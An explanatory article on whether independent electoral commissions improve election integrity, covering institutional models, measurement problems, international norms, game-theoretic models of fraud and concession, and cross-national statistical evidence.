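# Independence of electoral management bodies and its effect on election integrity

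## What election commissions do and what their independence means

An electoral management body is the institution, or set of institutions, that runs the essential parts of a country's elections. In many countries it is a commission, with a few members who make the decisions and a permanent staff who carry them out. Elsewhere a government ministry or local authorities do the work. Either way there is a conflict of interest, because the people in office control the money, buildings, police and civil servants needed to hold the elections that decide whether they stay in office. For example, a minister may oversee the voter roll for an election in which she is a candidate.

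Joseph (2021), in *Independence in Electoral Management*, a primer from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, recounts that the first countries to hold democratic elections gave little thought to the neutrality of the organisers and handed the job to a ministry. Decolonisation in Africa and Asia, and later the transitions in Latin America and Eastern Europe, produced many new democracies whose courts and civic groups were too young to restrain a ministry that cheated, so constitution-writers there tried separating the organisers from the government altogether. India's 1949 constitution was the first post-colonial independence constitution to provide for an election commission.

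### The tasks, and how each can tilt a result

The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2025), a British body that supports democratic institutions abroad, lists five core tasks: deciding who may vote, receiving and validating nominations, administering the polls, counting the votes and tabulating them. Many commissions have other duties too, such as drawing constituency boundaries, policing party finance or ruling on disputes. In *Electoral management and the organisational determinants of electoral integrity*, James, Garnett and colleagues group this work into organising, monitoring and certifying. They argue that none of it is purely technical, because front-line officials have discretion over how to apply the rules and where to spend the money.

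A partisan official can abuse that discretion. *Electoral Integrity Global Report 2025* (Garnett, James and Caal-Lam, 2025) includes the questionnaire from a long-running expert survey. The table draws mainly on its questions, which cover many of the possible abuses.

| Task | What officials who favour one side could do |
|---|---|
| Voter roll | Leave eligible citizens off it, or keep ineligible names on it, in the districts where that helps |
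| Candidate and party registration | Keep a strong rival off the ballot on a technicality |
| Polling | Send too few ballot papers to some stations; turn voters away over paperwork |
| Count and tabulation | Stuff unguarded boxes; misreport a station's totals |
| Certification | Delay the result, or declare one that the counts do not support |
| Constituency boundaries | Draw lines that waste the other side's votes |
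| Party finance | Pursue the opposition's accounts and overlook the ruling party's use of state resources |
| Disputes | Dismiss complaints from one side |

Most of these abuses happen somewhere other than the ballot box on polling day. In Guyana, the local Transparency Institute accepted that voting in the 2025 election was largely peaceful, but judged that failings including compromised voter lists and a dysfunctional commission had badly damaged the contest (Kaieteur News, 2026). These are a watchdog's allegations, which a court might not accept. In Pakistan's February 2024 election, the commission's own decisions drew complaints. According to the Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Understanding election commissions as interdependent institutions*, the commission held the vote after the constitutional deadline, barred Imran Khan's party from using its symbol, a cricket bat, and was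 slow to announce the results.

Countries differ in how many of these powers they put in one place. Cheeseman and Elklit (2020) point out in *Understanding and Assessing Electoral Commission Independence* that Kenya's commission handles boundaries, registration, much of voter education and the election itself, and that Zimbabwe's helps to draft the regulations it then enforces. Peru divides the work among three bodies, one to organise the vote, one to settle disputes and one to keep the electoral roll. A commission with more powers is more attractive to anyone who wants to control it. When the powers are divided, a dishonest government has more bodies it can try to influence, but it gains less from each.

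### Three models

International IDEA sorts countries into three models according to who runs elections under the law. In the independent model, a body outside the executive runs them. For example, a 2010 law set up New Zealand's three-member Electoral Commission as an arm's-length public body and requires it to act independently. In the governmental model, a ministry or local authorities run elections. The Czech Republic switched from the independent model to this one in 1995, and Joseph knows of no later switch in that direction. In the mixed model, officials do the practical work under an independent body. In the Netherlands, a seven-member Electoral Council registers parties and candidates and determines the final result, while the interior ministry and the municipalities produce the voting materials and organise the voting.

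In September 2021, according to Joseph's primer, 63.7 per cent of countries had the independent model, 20.5 per cent the governmental and 13.5 per cent the mixed. The remaining 2.3 per cent held no national elections. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy has since put the independent share at more than 64 per cent, so little has changed. These shares are not weighted by population, so Montserrat counts for as much as India. The database covers 217 countries and territories, according to ACE's *Who Organizes Elections?*, a page in an online encyclopaedia of election administration.

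The database recorded 17 changes of model between 2006 and 2021, all to the independent model. The countries that changed include New Zealand, Tunisia, Syria, Oman and Egypt. Egypt has the lowest election-integrity score of any country in the 2025 global report, 11 out of 100. A country's legal texts determine its model, and statistical comparisons across countries mostly find that the model alone predicts little about the quality of elections.

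### Formal independence, actual independence, impartiality and capacity

Much confusion in this field comes from using one word, "independence", for four properties.

- Formal independence (also called de jure independence) is what constitutions and laws provide: who appoints the members, who can remove them, who sets the budget.
- Actual independence (de facto independence, or autonomy) is how far a commission decides free of government and party pressure in practice.
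- Impartiality is applying the rules in the same way to every side.
- Capacity is the staff, money and skill to do the job.

Writers use other labels for the same distinctions. Joseph contrasts "structural" with "functional" independence, and Cheeseman and Elklit contrast "formal" with "informal".

Cheeseman and Elklit define informal independence as the extent to which people follow the formal rules in practice. This definition covers the common case in which a president telephones a commissioner whom the law protects, but not cases like Hungary's, where the government controlled appointments without breaking any rule. Hungarian law requires a two-thirds vote of parliament to appoint the National Election Commission, but this did not ensure cross-party consent because the governing coalition held two-thirds of the seats and chose the members alone. In New Zealand, by contrast, custom protects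 the commission where the law does not. The minister of justice has legal authority to decide the content of the commission's yearly statement of intent, in effect its business plan, but according to Joseph, using that power would cause a controversy because the country takes a neutral public service for granted.

Elections run by a ministry can also be well regarded. Czechia, which uses the governmental model, scores 72 out of 100 in the 2025 global report, the same as France and Italy. India, whose commission has constitutional status, scores 52. Nigeria, whose constitution forbids party members to sit on its Independent National Electoral Commission, scores 43. The scores cover campaign media, party finance and much else that election officials don't control, so they cannot show that the Czech ministry is better at its job than the Indian commission.

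Thailand is the hardest case for the view that independence and impartiality are the same thing. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy describes an election commission that dates from the late 1990s, has high formal independence and can disqualify candidates, propose the dissolution of entire parties and refuse permits to domestic election monitors. It answers to judges and other formally independent institutions. In the Foundation's reading, its purpose was to protect an unelected conservative elite against elected politicians, so more independence would make matters worse. One could fairly object that a commission serving an elite is not independent at all. The usual definitions are ambiguous on this point because they refer to freedom from "government", based on the assumption that the government holds the power.

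Some commissions seek impartiality by including the parties instead of keeping them out. After 1989 this model spread through Central and Eastern Europe, where the secret police had recruited so many informers that few citizens seemed neutral to everyone. The parties' nominees were there to police one another. If half the members come from the ruling side and half from the opposition, the government cannot dictate decisions, but in a polarised country the commission may deadlock, as Joseph warns. Failing to certify a result helps whichever side gains from delay, even though the commission has not voted in anyone's favour. Joseph recommends an odd number of members to break ties. If all the members come from parties, however, an odd number gives one side a majority, which is why choosing the last member or the chair causes so much trouble.

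Capacity is easy to overlook because a lack of it can look like bias. Cheeseman and Elklit note that a commission with very few staff may find it almost impossible to protect ballot papers before an election and votes afterwards. An election can therefore be stolen even if the commission running it is honest. When a polling station in an opposition town runs out of ballot papers, an observer there cannot be sure whether the cause is malice or bad planning.

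Governments can also weaken a commission's independence by limiting its capacity. A commission may control how it spends its budget but still depend on the treasury for the amount. Kenya's and South Africa's commissions have both struggled with inadequate allocations or cuts over several electoral cycles. Most independent commissions also have too few permanent staff to hold an election, so they borrow teachers, civil servants and police officers who work for the government. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy concludes that "independent" is the wrong word and that people should think of commissions as interdependent. It is right that commissions depend on other bodies, but "interdependent" is less helpful because it describes every public body. It is more useful to identify which particular dependence a government could exploit.

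### How researchers measure these things

Formal independence is the easiest to measure, because a researcher can read the law. James and colleagues list what a coder looks for: how the body's president and members are appointed, how long they serve, who can dismiss them and on what grounds, who decides the budget, and to whom the body reports. Two coders reading the same statute should mostly agree. The drawback is that the Hungarian rule would score well on this measure.

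For actual independence the standard source is V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, a research project that asks country experts to rate political institutions and whose series go back as far as 1789. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook* (2026) gives the question in full. Experts judge whether the body has "autonomy from government to apply election laws and administrative rules impartially", on this scale (paraphrased):

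- 0: The government, the military or another de facto ruler controls the body.
- 1: The body has some autonomy on some issues, but on those that influence the outcome it is partial to the ruler.
- 2: It has some autonomy and is also partial, and the effect on the outcome is unclear.
- 3: It is autonomous and impartial almost all the time, and any influence on it is minor and does not affect the outcome.
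- 4: It is autonomous and applies the rules impartially.

A statistical model converts the experts' ratings into a continuous score. In a separate question, also on a scale from 0 to 4, experts rate capacity, meaning whether the commission has enough staff and resources to run an election well.

The autonomy question combines independence and impartiality, so a commission that is free of the government but biased towards the opposition has no obvious place on the scale. The steps between 1 and 3 also depend on whether the bias affected the outcome of the election, so an expert has to judge the election in order to rate the commission. If researchers then find that highly rated commissions go with good elections, part of that correlation comes from how the ratings were made.

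The problem gets worse when the outcome is V-Dem's own Clean Elections Index. The index combines eight indicators, including the commission's autonomy and capacity, so anyone who correlates autonomy with the index is partly correlating autonomy with itself. The 2026 edition of V-Dem keeps both indicators and reports that 0.484 of the variation in autonomy is unique to that indicator, so it shares roughly half its variation with the others. International IDEA's Credible Elections measure has the same problem because its ten indicators include the same two ratings. Careful researchers remove both ratings before testing anything, or use an outcome from another source.

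Another source is the Perceptions of Electoral Integrity survey, which Garnett and colleagues run. Election integrity means, roughly, how far an election meets accepted standards before, during and after polling day. The survey covers eleven stages of an election, from the electoral laws to the conduct of the electoral authorities. About a month after each national election, the researchers ask academic specialists on the country to respond to statements such as "The election authorities were impartial" and "Some opposition candidates were prevented from running". They then rescale the answers so that a higher score is always better. The survey now covers 643 elections in 170 countries.

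Its weakness is that few experts respond. The project tries to identify at least forty experts for each election, but only 10 per cent replied in 2024, giving 375 replies for 57 elections, or fewer than seven per election. A gap of two or three points between countries is therefore not meaningful. The questionnaire covers impartiality, performance, openness to scrutiny and the information given to citizens, but not independence itself. The replies can help show whether a commission behaved well, but not whether it did so because it was independent.

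Cheeseman and Elklit provide a framework for observers and journalists who have to judge a single commission. Its eleven criteria cover three kinds of autonomy: institutional and leadership, functional and decision-making, and financial and budgetary. The assessor answers questions on each criterion, grades it "highly satisfactory", "fairly satisfactory" or "not satisfactory", and combines the grades into an overall verdict. Cheeseman and Elklit advise a fresh assessment at every election, since relations between a ruling party and a commission can change quickly. In their own trials on Kenya, Albania and Nepal, they were confident that no commission was highly independent, but in some cases they found it hard to choose between "moderately independent" and "not independent".

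### What international norms require

General Comment No. 25, which the UN Human Rights Committee adopted in 1996, is one of three texts that critics often cite when they fault a government over its election commission. It interprets the right to vote in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Paragraph 20 calls on states to set up an independent electoral authority to supervise the process and ensure that it is fair, impartial and lawful. Because the authority's role is to supervise, a ministry may print the ballots and staff the polling stations as long as an independent body oversees its work. The Dutch arrangement seems to meet this standard.

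The *Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* (2002) comes from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. It requires an impartial body to apply electoral law in every country, but it requires independent commissions, at every level down to the polling station, only where administrators have no longstanding tradition of acting independently of those in power. The exception for countries with such a tradition is sensible, and it also lets old democracies comply without changing anything. The Code does not specify who decides whether a country has the tradition.

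Article 17 of the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance (2007) commits states parties to establish and strengthen independent and impartial national electoral bodies that manage elections rather than only supervise them. A purely governmental model appears to fall short of this commitment.

Joseph gives two answers on whether these norms are legally binding. He describes General Comment 25 as creating a legally binding obligation, but shortly afterwards writes that international standards are not legally binding and that countries adopt them voluntarily. Whether a norm is binding depends mostly on the legal form of the text. The Covenant and the African Charter are treaties, so they bind the states that have joined them. The General Comment is the committee's interpretation of the Covenant, which carries authority but is not treaty law, and the Venice Commission's Code is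 guidance. Joseph also notes that no internationally recognised standard defines an independent electoral body, and that in most contexts nobody can enforce the norms in practice. A government can therefore comply on paper by passing a law that puts the word "independent" in the commission's name.

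## Why a government would accept an independent commission: theories and formal models

Some governments have let an independent commission count the votes, even though this can lead to their losing power. Political scientists offer four explanations. The government may want protection in case it ends up in opposition, it may want to assure its rivals that elections are worth contesting, it may be responding to pressure or examples from abroad, or it may set up a commission that looks independent but remains under its control. More than one explanation can apply to the same country.

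The insurance argument holds that a ruling party that expects to lose power would rather face later elections run by a neutral body than by a ministry its rivals control. Scholars of courts have a similar theory, in which governments facing strong competition protect judges so that their successors cannot use the courts against them. Such a party wants the commission to have real independence, because its rivals would control a commission that obeys the government once they took office.

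The promise argument applies to a ruling party that expects to win but also expects its opponents to dispute the result. It gives up control so that opponents will accept its victory. The promise argument therefore implies that a government delegates when the polls look good, while the insurance argument implies that it delegates when the polls turn against it.

Foreign pressure works through aid, investment and reputation, and governments also copy one another. Langford, Schiel and Wilson (2021), in *The Rise of Electoral Management Bodies*, report that by 2013 more than 54 per cent of states had some form of electoral oversight in their constitutions, nearly double the level before the mid-1970s. Independent commissions are most common in democratising regions such as Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. This pattern is only weak evidence of imitation, because ruling parties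 in these regions also had new rivals to insure against or reassure.

A government gives up the least power when it creates a commission only for show. Before Senegal's 1998 legislative elections, the ruling party set up a national election observatory, and President Abdou Diouf personally appointed its head. Langford and colleagues cite data in which only about 53 per cent of the states that report an independent commission meet basic standards for free and fair elections. Insurance can hardly explain why Syria moved to the independent model, since its government was not preparing to go into opposition. Langford and colleagues suggest looking at who designed the commission, because real autonomy is unlikely if one party dominated the process and decided alone.

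### A promise that opponents can believe

Magaloni (2010), in *The Game of Electoral Fraud and the Ousting of Authoritarian Rule*, models the promise argument as a game between a ruling party and two opposition parties. After the vote, the ruling party decides whether to commit fraud, and then each opposition party in turn accepts the result or protests. If only one protests, the army stays loyal and the ruling party survives. If both protest, the army may change sides, and anyone could end up in power.

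A ruling party can get away with fraud by making concessions to one opposition party. Magaloni's example is Mexico in 1988, when the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) stole the presidential election from Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas. The conservative National Action Party (PAN) at first joined the other parties in calling for the election to be annulled, but then backed away. Troops were waiting in the basements of buildings in central Mexico City, and the official results gave the PAN enough seats to block constitutional changes.

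In the version of the game where voters know whether there was fraud, nobody protests against a clean election, because moderate voters would punish a party for a false accusation. Magaloni then considers voters who don't know. Radical opposition voters assume there was fraud unless both opposition parties accept the result, while moderate ones believe there was fraud only if both parties allege it. When radicals outnumber moderates, each opposition party gains voters by alleging fraud if the other does not, so a ruling party can win honestly and still face a disputed result.

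A ruling party cannot convince its opponents that it won't cheat just by promising not to, because a party that meant to cheat would make the same promise. It has to make cheating impossible, and one way is to hand the election to a commission it does not control. Magaloni argues that a ruling party will do so only if it expects to win without fraud and its opponents could harm it even after a clean victory.

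Magaloni finds both conditions in Mexico in 1994. After the Zapatista uprising and the murder of the PRI's presidential candidate, President Carlos Salinas feared violence over the result. Every major poll gave his party a large lead. The PRI gave up its unilateral control of the board of the Federal Electoral Institute, and because it had lost its two-thirds majority in the lower house, it could not reverse the reform after the election. Salinas also worried about foreign investors, who were already moving out of peso debt. But Magaloni argues that the reform was aimed mainly at Cárdenas's party and its supporters, who would otherwise have taken to the streets.

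In Gabon, the threat was absent. President Omar Bongo had promised an independent electoral commission, but he dropped the promise after beating a divided opposition by a huge margin in 1998.

One case chosen to illustrate a theory cannot test it, and Salinas's motives can be interpreted in other ways. His party had nearly lost in 1988 and may also have wanted insurance against a future defeat. But Salinas had seen polls indicating that his party was safe for another term, which weakens that explanation.

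### Chernykh and Svolik: why third parties matter most in close elections

Chernykh and Svolik (2015), in *Third-party actors and the success of democracy*, model an incumbent, an opposition and a third party, which may be an election commission, a court or a group of observers. The politicians decide whether to manipulate the election and whether to accept its outcome, knowing that a refusal can end in a damaging confrontation. The third party has no troops, so its influence comes from giving people information about fraud, which makes protest more or less likely to succeed.

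This example uses illustrative numbers that do not come from the paper. Suppose that office is worth 10 to each side, conceding is worth 0, and a post-election confrontation reduces each side's payoff by 4. If the incumbent wins a confrontation with probability *p*, its expected payoff from fighting is 10*p* − 4, so it refuses to concede when *p* exceeds 0.4. The opposition wins with probability 1 − *p*, so it refuses to concede when *p* is below 0.6.

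| *p* | Value of fighting to the incumbent | Value of fighting to the opposition | Who would refuse to concede a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3 | 5 | Opposition only |
| 0.3 | −1 | 3 | Opposition only |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Either side |
| 0.7 | 3 | −1 | Incumbent only |
| 0.9 | 5 | −3 | Incumbent only |

If the more popular side is also more likely to win a confrontation, a side that loses badly will concede, because *p* is low for a badly beaten incumbent and high when the opposition is badly beaten. When the election is close, *p* is near the middle and whoever loses would rather fight. This is why Chernykh and Svolik find that third parties help most in close elections, when the threat of confrontation alone is not enough to make the loser comply.

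Now suppose that *p* depends on what the public believes. Let *q* be the probability the public assigns to the incumbent having really won, and let *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*q*, because protesters turn out and soldiers hesitate when they think the government stole the vote. The race is close, so *q* starts at 0.5. If a ministry runs the election and always declares for the government, its announcement gives the public no information about who won, so *q* and *p* both stay at 0.5. The opposition fights, and each side's expected payoff is 1.

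With a commission that everyone believes to be accurate, the losing side concedes. If the commission announces that the incumbent lost, *q* falls to 0 and *p* to 0.2, and fighting is worth −2 to the incumbent, so it concedes. If the commission announces that the incumbent won, *p* rises to 0.8 and the opposition concedes for the same reason. There is no confrontation, and each side has an expected payoff of 5.

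A biased commission can also do this. Suppose it always declares for the incumbent when the incumbent won, and covers up 40 per cent of the incumbent's defeats. The public knows this. When the commission declares for the incumbent, *q* is about 0.71 and *p* about 0.63, which is just high enough for the opposition to give in. The incumbent then expects 7 and the opposition 3, and both do better than in a fight. If the commission covers up more than half of the defeats, the opposition stops believing it and fights.

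Chernykh and Svolik similarly conclude that a third party need not be impartial to have political consequences, and that both sides will accept one with a moderate bias towards the incumbent. The incumbent in the toy model is easier to satisfy than theirs, since it would accept even an accurate commission to avoid a fight.

This result is about getting losers to comply, a narrower aim than election integrity. In the simplified example where 40 per cent of defeats are covered up, the side that lost the vote takes office in one close election out of five. Most scholars of election commissions still hold that commissions must be autonomous, and Langford and colleagues treat Chernykh and Svolik as a notable exception. A country coming out of a civil war might reasonably accept such a bargain for a while. It is much harder to defend as a permanent arrangement, although the incumbent will have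 strong reason to keep it.

In the same example, an incumbent would refuse a commission if the public already gave it an 80 per cent chance of having won. In that case *p* is 0.68 and the opposition concedes without a commission. The incumbent then always keeps office, whereas an accurate commission would remove it one time in five. Chernykh and Svolik similarly find that incumbents adopt third parties with real influence when they fear that a narrow victory might lead to a damaging confrontation. On this account, a government accepts a commission so that the opposition will accept its victory, which differs from both the insurance argument and the idea that it is giving in to its critics.

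In *Electoral Integrity, the Concession of Power, and the Disciplining Role of Protests*, Duley and Gai (2023) model how doubt about the electoral process affects compliance with election results, and use it to explain why incumbents in advanced democracies are less willing to step aside than the standard theory suggests. According to the University of Auckland's *Why do some politicians cling to power after electoral defeat?* (2023), they also argue that uncertainty makes it harder for citizens to coordinate a protest. A politician who plans to reject a defeat therefore has a reason to discredit the commission well before the vote.

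Voters may also expect a conflict after the election. Levin (2013) examines when they might vote for the party they like least to avoid one. If they do, the result will not reflect their preferences even if the votes are counted honestly.

### The local agents who commit the fraud

The models so far assume that the incumbent alone decides whether to commit fraud. In practice, most electoral fraud is the work of many local operatives, and Rundlett and Svolik (2016), in *Deliver the Vote! Micromotives and Macrobehavior in Electoral Fraud*, ask why they would take the risk. In their model, the incumbent can reward operatives for the votes in their district only if it wins, and operatives who cheated face punishment if it loses.

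An agent who cheats gets a reward *w* for each added vote if the incumbent wins and a penalty *c* for each added vote if it loses, so an agent expects to gain from cheating when the incumbent's chance of winning exceeds *c*/(*c* + *w*). Agents know only how popular the incumbent is in their own district, and from this they have to guess how popular it is elsewhere and therefore what the other agents will do.

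Gieczewski, Rundlett and colleagues (2024) corrected the formula for the reward in a *Corrigendum* to the paper. The thresholds at which agents start to cheat and the incumbent starts to win did not change. In their corrected example, an agent can add 20 percentage points to the incumbent's share, local support varies by up to 10 points around the national figure, the penalty is 1 and office is worth 70. The incumbent offers a reward of 3.62, agents cheat wherever local support is above 29 per cent, and the incumbent wins if its real national support is above 34 per cent.

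Rundlett and Svolik conclude that agents behave like a herd and so rarely deliver the amount of fraud the incumbent would want. When the incumbent's real support is 60 per cent, it needs no help, but every agent cheats because they all expect it to win. When its support is 32 per cent, it would win if every agent cheated, but only about two-thirds do, and it finishes with roughly 45 per cent.

In the example, doubling the penalty raises the real support the incumbent needs only from 34 to 36 per cent, because the incumbent responds with bigger rewards. Halving the number of votes each agent can add raises it to 43 per cent. A commission that appoints its own polling staff, or publishes the count from every polling station, reduces the number of votes an agent can add. These results are for one set of numbers, and Gieczewski and colleagues found no simple general rule for how the size of the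 possible fraud affects the outcome.

Where the agents work also matters. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Electoral College and Election Fraud*, argue that a national popular vote gives parties a reason to manipulate votes in places they dominate, such as states where they control the executive, the legislature and the courts. An electoral college moves the incentive to swing states, where divided control makes fraud harder and riskier. An independent commission could have a similar effect without changing the voting system, if it controls its local staff.

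### Courts that deter fraud when competition is low

In Rundlett and Svolik's model, agents have nothing to fear if their side wins. Chernykh and Svolik's argument relies on the threat of a confrontation. In *The Risk of Protest Won't Stop Election Manipulation*, Harvey (2023) argues that fear of protest does not keep elections clean, and he offers a theory in which courts deter manipulation without it.

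Authoritarian governments often give judges formal protection to reassure investors, police junior officials and gain some legitimacy, reasons that have little to do with elections. Opposition parties then bring more electoral fraud cases, even when they expect to lose most of them, because a case brings publicity. Judges occasionally rule against the government, which lets some of these rulings stand because courts that never ruled against it would be no use to it. Local officials learn that they could be punished even if their party stays in power. In Russia, more than 1,000 agents of the ruling party faced judicial penalties after the 2016 election, and in 2019 a court fined a precinct commission member 40,000 roubles for falsifying two ballots in the party's favour.

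The government tolerates an independent commission only while the stakes are low. When an election becomes competitive, it threatens or bribes judges, and the commission's formal protection stops working. Formal independence should therefore reduce fraud most where there is little competition.

Harvey tested this on 1,009 election years in 130 countries between 1945 and 2014, excluding liberal democracies and weighting the data to make countries with and without judicial reforms comparable. In a typical, more authoritarian case, a reform in the year before an election was associated with a fall in fraud of about 12 per cent of the measure's range. The association disappeared as competition rose, and it was also absent in countries with special election courts, which a government can fill with loyal judges while leaving the ordinary courts alone. Both the reform and fraud measures come from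 V-Dem, so part of the link may reflect how its experts rate countries. Governments also choose when to reform, and weighting can correct only for measured differences.

Harvey finds that institutions help most when competition is low, while Chernykh and Svolik find that they help most in close elections. Much of this apparent disagreement goes away once one separates the two kinds of independence. Chernykh and Svolik show how useful a third party is if people believe what it announces, and Harvey shows what happens to legal protection when a government has a strong reason to break it. A commission is most useful in a close election, which is also when the government is most tempted to pressure it. Cross-country statistics address the separate question of whether courts and news media can substitute for a weak commission.

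### What the models assume

Nearly all of these arguments depend on someone being able to punish cheating. In the toy example, suppose that the army obeys the government whatever the commission announces, so that *p* never falls below 0.5. The incumbent will then refuse to concede even when an accurate commission declares its defeat. Magaloni concludes that commissions will mostly be window dressing without a credible threat of domestic revolt, though she acknowledges that her model takes the army's behaviour as given. Harvey's theory shows that the threat can come from judges instead of crowds, but these must be judges whom the government has chosen to tolerate.

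Repression weakens the threat, but it has risks. *Surviving Elections*, a cross-national statistical study, finds that election violence raises the incumbent's chance of victory but can lead to dangerous unrest afterwards. Blatant fraud can also discourage protest by showing how strong the regime is. In that case, a commission that exposes the fraud might make people less willing to protest.

The models also require elections to recur. Chernykh (2011), in *When Will Parties Comply with Electoral Results?*, studied parties in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union between 1990 and 2009. She found that when losing parties decided whether to accept a result, their most prominent consideration was their chance of winning later. The quality of the election mattered too, but parties accept some fraudulent results and reject some clean ones.

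Suppose, in the toy example, that a party that concedes keeps a 30 per cent chance of winning the next election, worth 3, and that a party that fights gives up that chance. The incumbent now refuses to concede only when *p* exceeds 0.7, instead of 0.4. If it expects its successors to ban it or jail its leaders, conceding no longer preserves that chance, and the threshold returns to 0.4. The same would be true of any vote held only once. A commission that protects the losers' right to compete again therefore makes today's result easier to accept, even if it does not improve the count.

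Finally, Magaloni assumes that the commission is independent once the ruling party has created it. Her solution requires that the ruling party and the opposition have equal representation on the board, that the commission control the process, and that the public hold it in high regard. She does not model commissioners who want promotion, fear prosecution or owe someone a favour. She also assumes that the ruling party gives up control once and cannot get it back, as in Mexico after 1994, where it lacked the votes to reverse the reform. A government that keeps those votes, or regains them at the next election, can reverse it.

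## Comparisons across countries: does formal independence improve elections?

Political scientists who compare countries disagree about whether independent electoral commissions make elections cleaner. Studies of a single region have mostly found that they do, while worldwide studies have mostly found no effect or a negative one.

Hartlyn, McCoy and Mustillo (2008) examined presidential elections in 19 Latin American regimes between 1980 and 2004. They found better elections under independent commissions, according to James and Garnett's *Are polarised elections the hardest to deliver?* (2023), and fairer elections where commissions were professional and where appointments were non-partisan, according to Langford and colleagues. For Africa, van Ham and Garnett's conference paper *Building Better Electoral Management?* cites two studies with positive results, by Fall and colleagues (2012)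 and by Hamberg and Erlich (2013). However, Birch (2011) found a negative relationship worldwide between formal independence and the quality of electoral practice, and Norris (2015) found no significant effect.

Most of this work uses regression to estimate how much higher or lower election quality scores are under an independent commission, after allowing for other differences such as national income. A result is significant if chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, usually less than one time in twenty. A result that isn't significant may mean that independent commissions have no effect, or that the data are too noisy to show one.

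### A global test with 1,047 elections

Birch and Van Ham (2017), in *Getting away with foul play?*, assembled 1,047 national elections held between 1990 and 2012 in 156 electoral regimes, mostly countries, plus a few cases such as Somaliland. They included every state that legally allowed several parties to compete, so the data range from old democracies to authoritarian governments that hold elections without intending to give up power.

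To measure election integrity, they averaged V-Dem's expert ratings of four kinds of abuse: vote buying, government intimidation, election violence, and other irregularities such as ballot-stuffing. They avoided broader measures because these often include a rating of the commission. Their average runs from 0 to 4, with 4 the cleanest, and closely matches V-Dem's overall measure of each election (correlation 0.86).

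Birch and Van Ham measured formal independence using International IDEA's 2006 classification, which put 102 of the countries they studied in the independent model, 25 in the governmental model and 24 in the mixed model. Countries with governmental models had cleaner elections on average than those with independent commissions. After Birch and Van Ham controlled for income, region, electoral system and other differences, the estimated effect of formal independence was still negative but no longer statistically significant.

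Actual independence gave a very different result. Moving from V-Dem's lowest rating of a commission's autonomy to its highest is associated with a gain of 1.3 points in integrity, about a third of the scale. The estimate uses fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself at other times, so lasting differences between countries such as Denmark and Burundi cannot produce it. Few countries ever cross the whole autonomy scale, and for an improvement of one point out of four, the estimate implies a gain of about a third of a point in integrity.

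Many commissions had room to improve. V-Dem's experts judged the commission independent and impartial in 29 per cent of the elections and almost so in another 31 per cent. They judged its independence ambiguous in 16 per cent, found some partiality in 12 per cent, and found clear government control in the remaining 12 per cent.

### Troubled countries are the ones that adopt commissions

Birch and Van Ham point out that many countries gave their electoral commissions formal independence because their elections were already going wrong. Comparing these countries with ones whose elections were already sound can therefore badly understate the benefit of independence.

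| | Four settled democracies | Six troubled countries |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs elections | A ministry throughout | A ministry at first, then a commission |
| Score before the reform | 90 | 50 |
| Score after the reform | 90 | 60 |

If commissions raised election scores from 50 to 60 in every country that adopted one, while countries where ministries run elections score 90, a researcher who had only the latest scores would wrongly conclude that commissions make elections 30 points worse.

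Controlling for whether a country is a settled democracy does not help in this example, because every settled democracy has a ministry and every troubled country has a commission, so the researcher cannot separate the two effects. Now suppose that two of the troubled countries kept their ministries and still score 50. Ministries still score higher in the raw comparison, by about 77 to 60. But among the troubled countries, commissions score higher by 60 to 50, so a researcher who compares countries within that group finds the true 10-point effect.

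Studies of a single region compare countries that are more alike. Latin American countries in 1980, for example, had more in common with one another than any of them had with Switzerland. This may be why regional studies find benefits that global ones miss. Birch and Van Ham's data are consistent with this explanation. When they left out the established democracies, most of which use governmental or mixed models, the relationship between formal independence and integrity turned positive, though it was still not significant.

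The same problem seems to show up clearly in a study by Langford and colleagues of 153 states between 1950 and 2019. They found that elections were more violent where the constitution provided for an independent electoral commission or court. Other things being equal, the odds of widespread violence were about 75 per cent higher. It is much more plausible that countries with violent elections write such clauses in the hope of stopping the violence than that the clauses cause it.

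Van Ham and Lindberg (2015), in *When Guardians Matter Most*, make the most direct attempt to resolve the conflict. They combined International IDEA's three models with V-Dem's expert ratings, from 0 to 4, of how free and fair each national election was. They let the effect of each model differ between free and less free regimes, and between countries with high and low quality of government. Without control variables, elections in free regimes were rated significantly worse when independent commissions ran them than when governments did. With the controls, the difference was no longer significant, and if anything independent commissions came out slightly ahead. Van Ham and Lindberg conclude that earlier results clashed because transitional and established democracies differ, as do well and badly governed countries. Their results remove much of the evidence that independent commissions make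 elections worse, but are weaker support for the claim that such commissions improve elections.

Comparing each country before and after its reform avoids some of these problems but introduces others. If a government reforms after its worst election in decades, the next election will probably be better even if the reform has no effect. The government may also have adopted a new constitution and freed the press in the same year, in which case some of the 10 points in the example are due to those changes.

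Birch and Van Ham could not compare formal independence within countries over time, because they had only one classification for each country, from 2006. A fixed-effects model has to drop a variable that never changes within a country. Using one label for every year also makes the result less accurate. In the example, labelling the troubled countries' earlier elections "commission" as well as their later ones gives an average of 55, and half of the gain disappears. To check for this problem, Birch and Van Ham repeated the test using only elections between 2007 and 2012, after the classification, and got substantively the same result.

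### What the word "independent" leaves out

Van Ham and Lindberg call the division into three models "very rough", and James and Garnett's work illustrates why. They list Armenia, Canada, Costa Rica, South Africa and Uruguay as typical of the independent model. The top five in their ranking of election authorities' performance are Finland, Costa Rica, Switzerland, Denmark and Taiwan. Costa Rica has an independent tribunal, while Denmark and Switzerland are textbook cases of the governmental model. Syria, which International IDEA had reclassified as independent by 2014, ranks among the lowest.

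Even the classification is uncertain. Van Ham and Lindberg compared International IDEA's data for 2006 and 2014 and counted 20 countries that had changed model, four of them away from independence (Monaco, Vanuatu, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines). But Joseph counts 17 changes in the same organisation's data up to 2021, all towards independence. Some of the earlier changes were probably corrections to the coding, not new laws. Four doubtful cases matter a good deal when so few countries changed model.

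Langford and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between a country's formal model of electoral management and V-Dem's rating of its commission's autonomy. They also found that the number of states with independent electoral oversight in their constitutions rose from 11 in 1950 to 75 in 2013, without a comparable rise in average actual independence. Neither finding proves that legal protection is useless. If the countries that adopt independent commissions are the ones whose governments interfere most, the correlation will be low even when the law helps a little in each of them.

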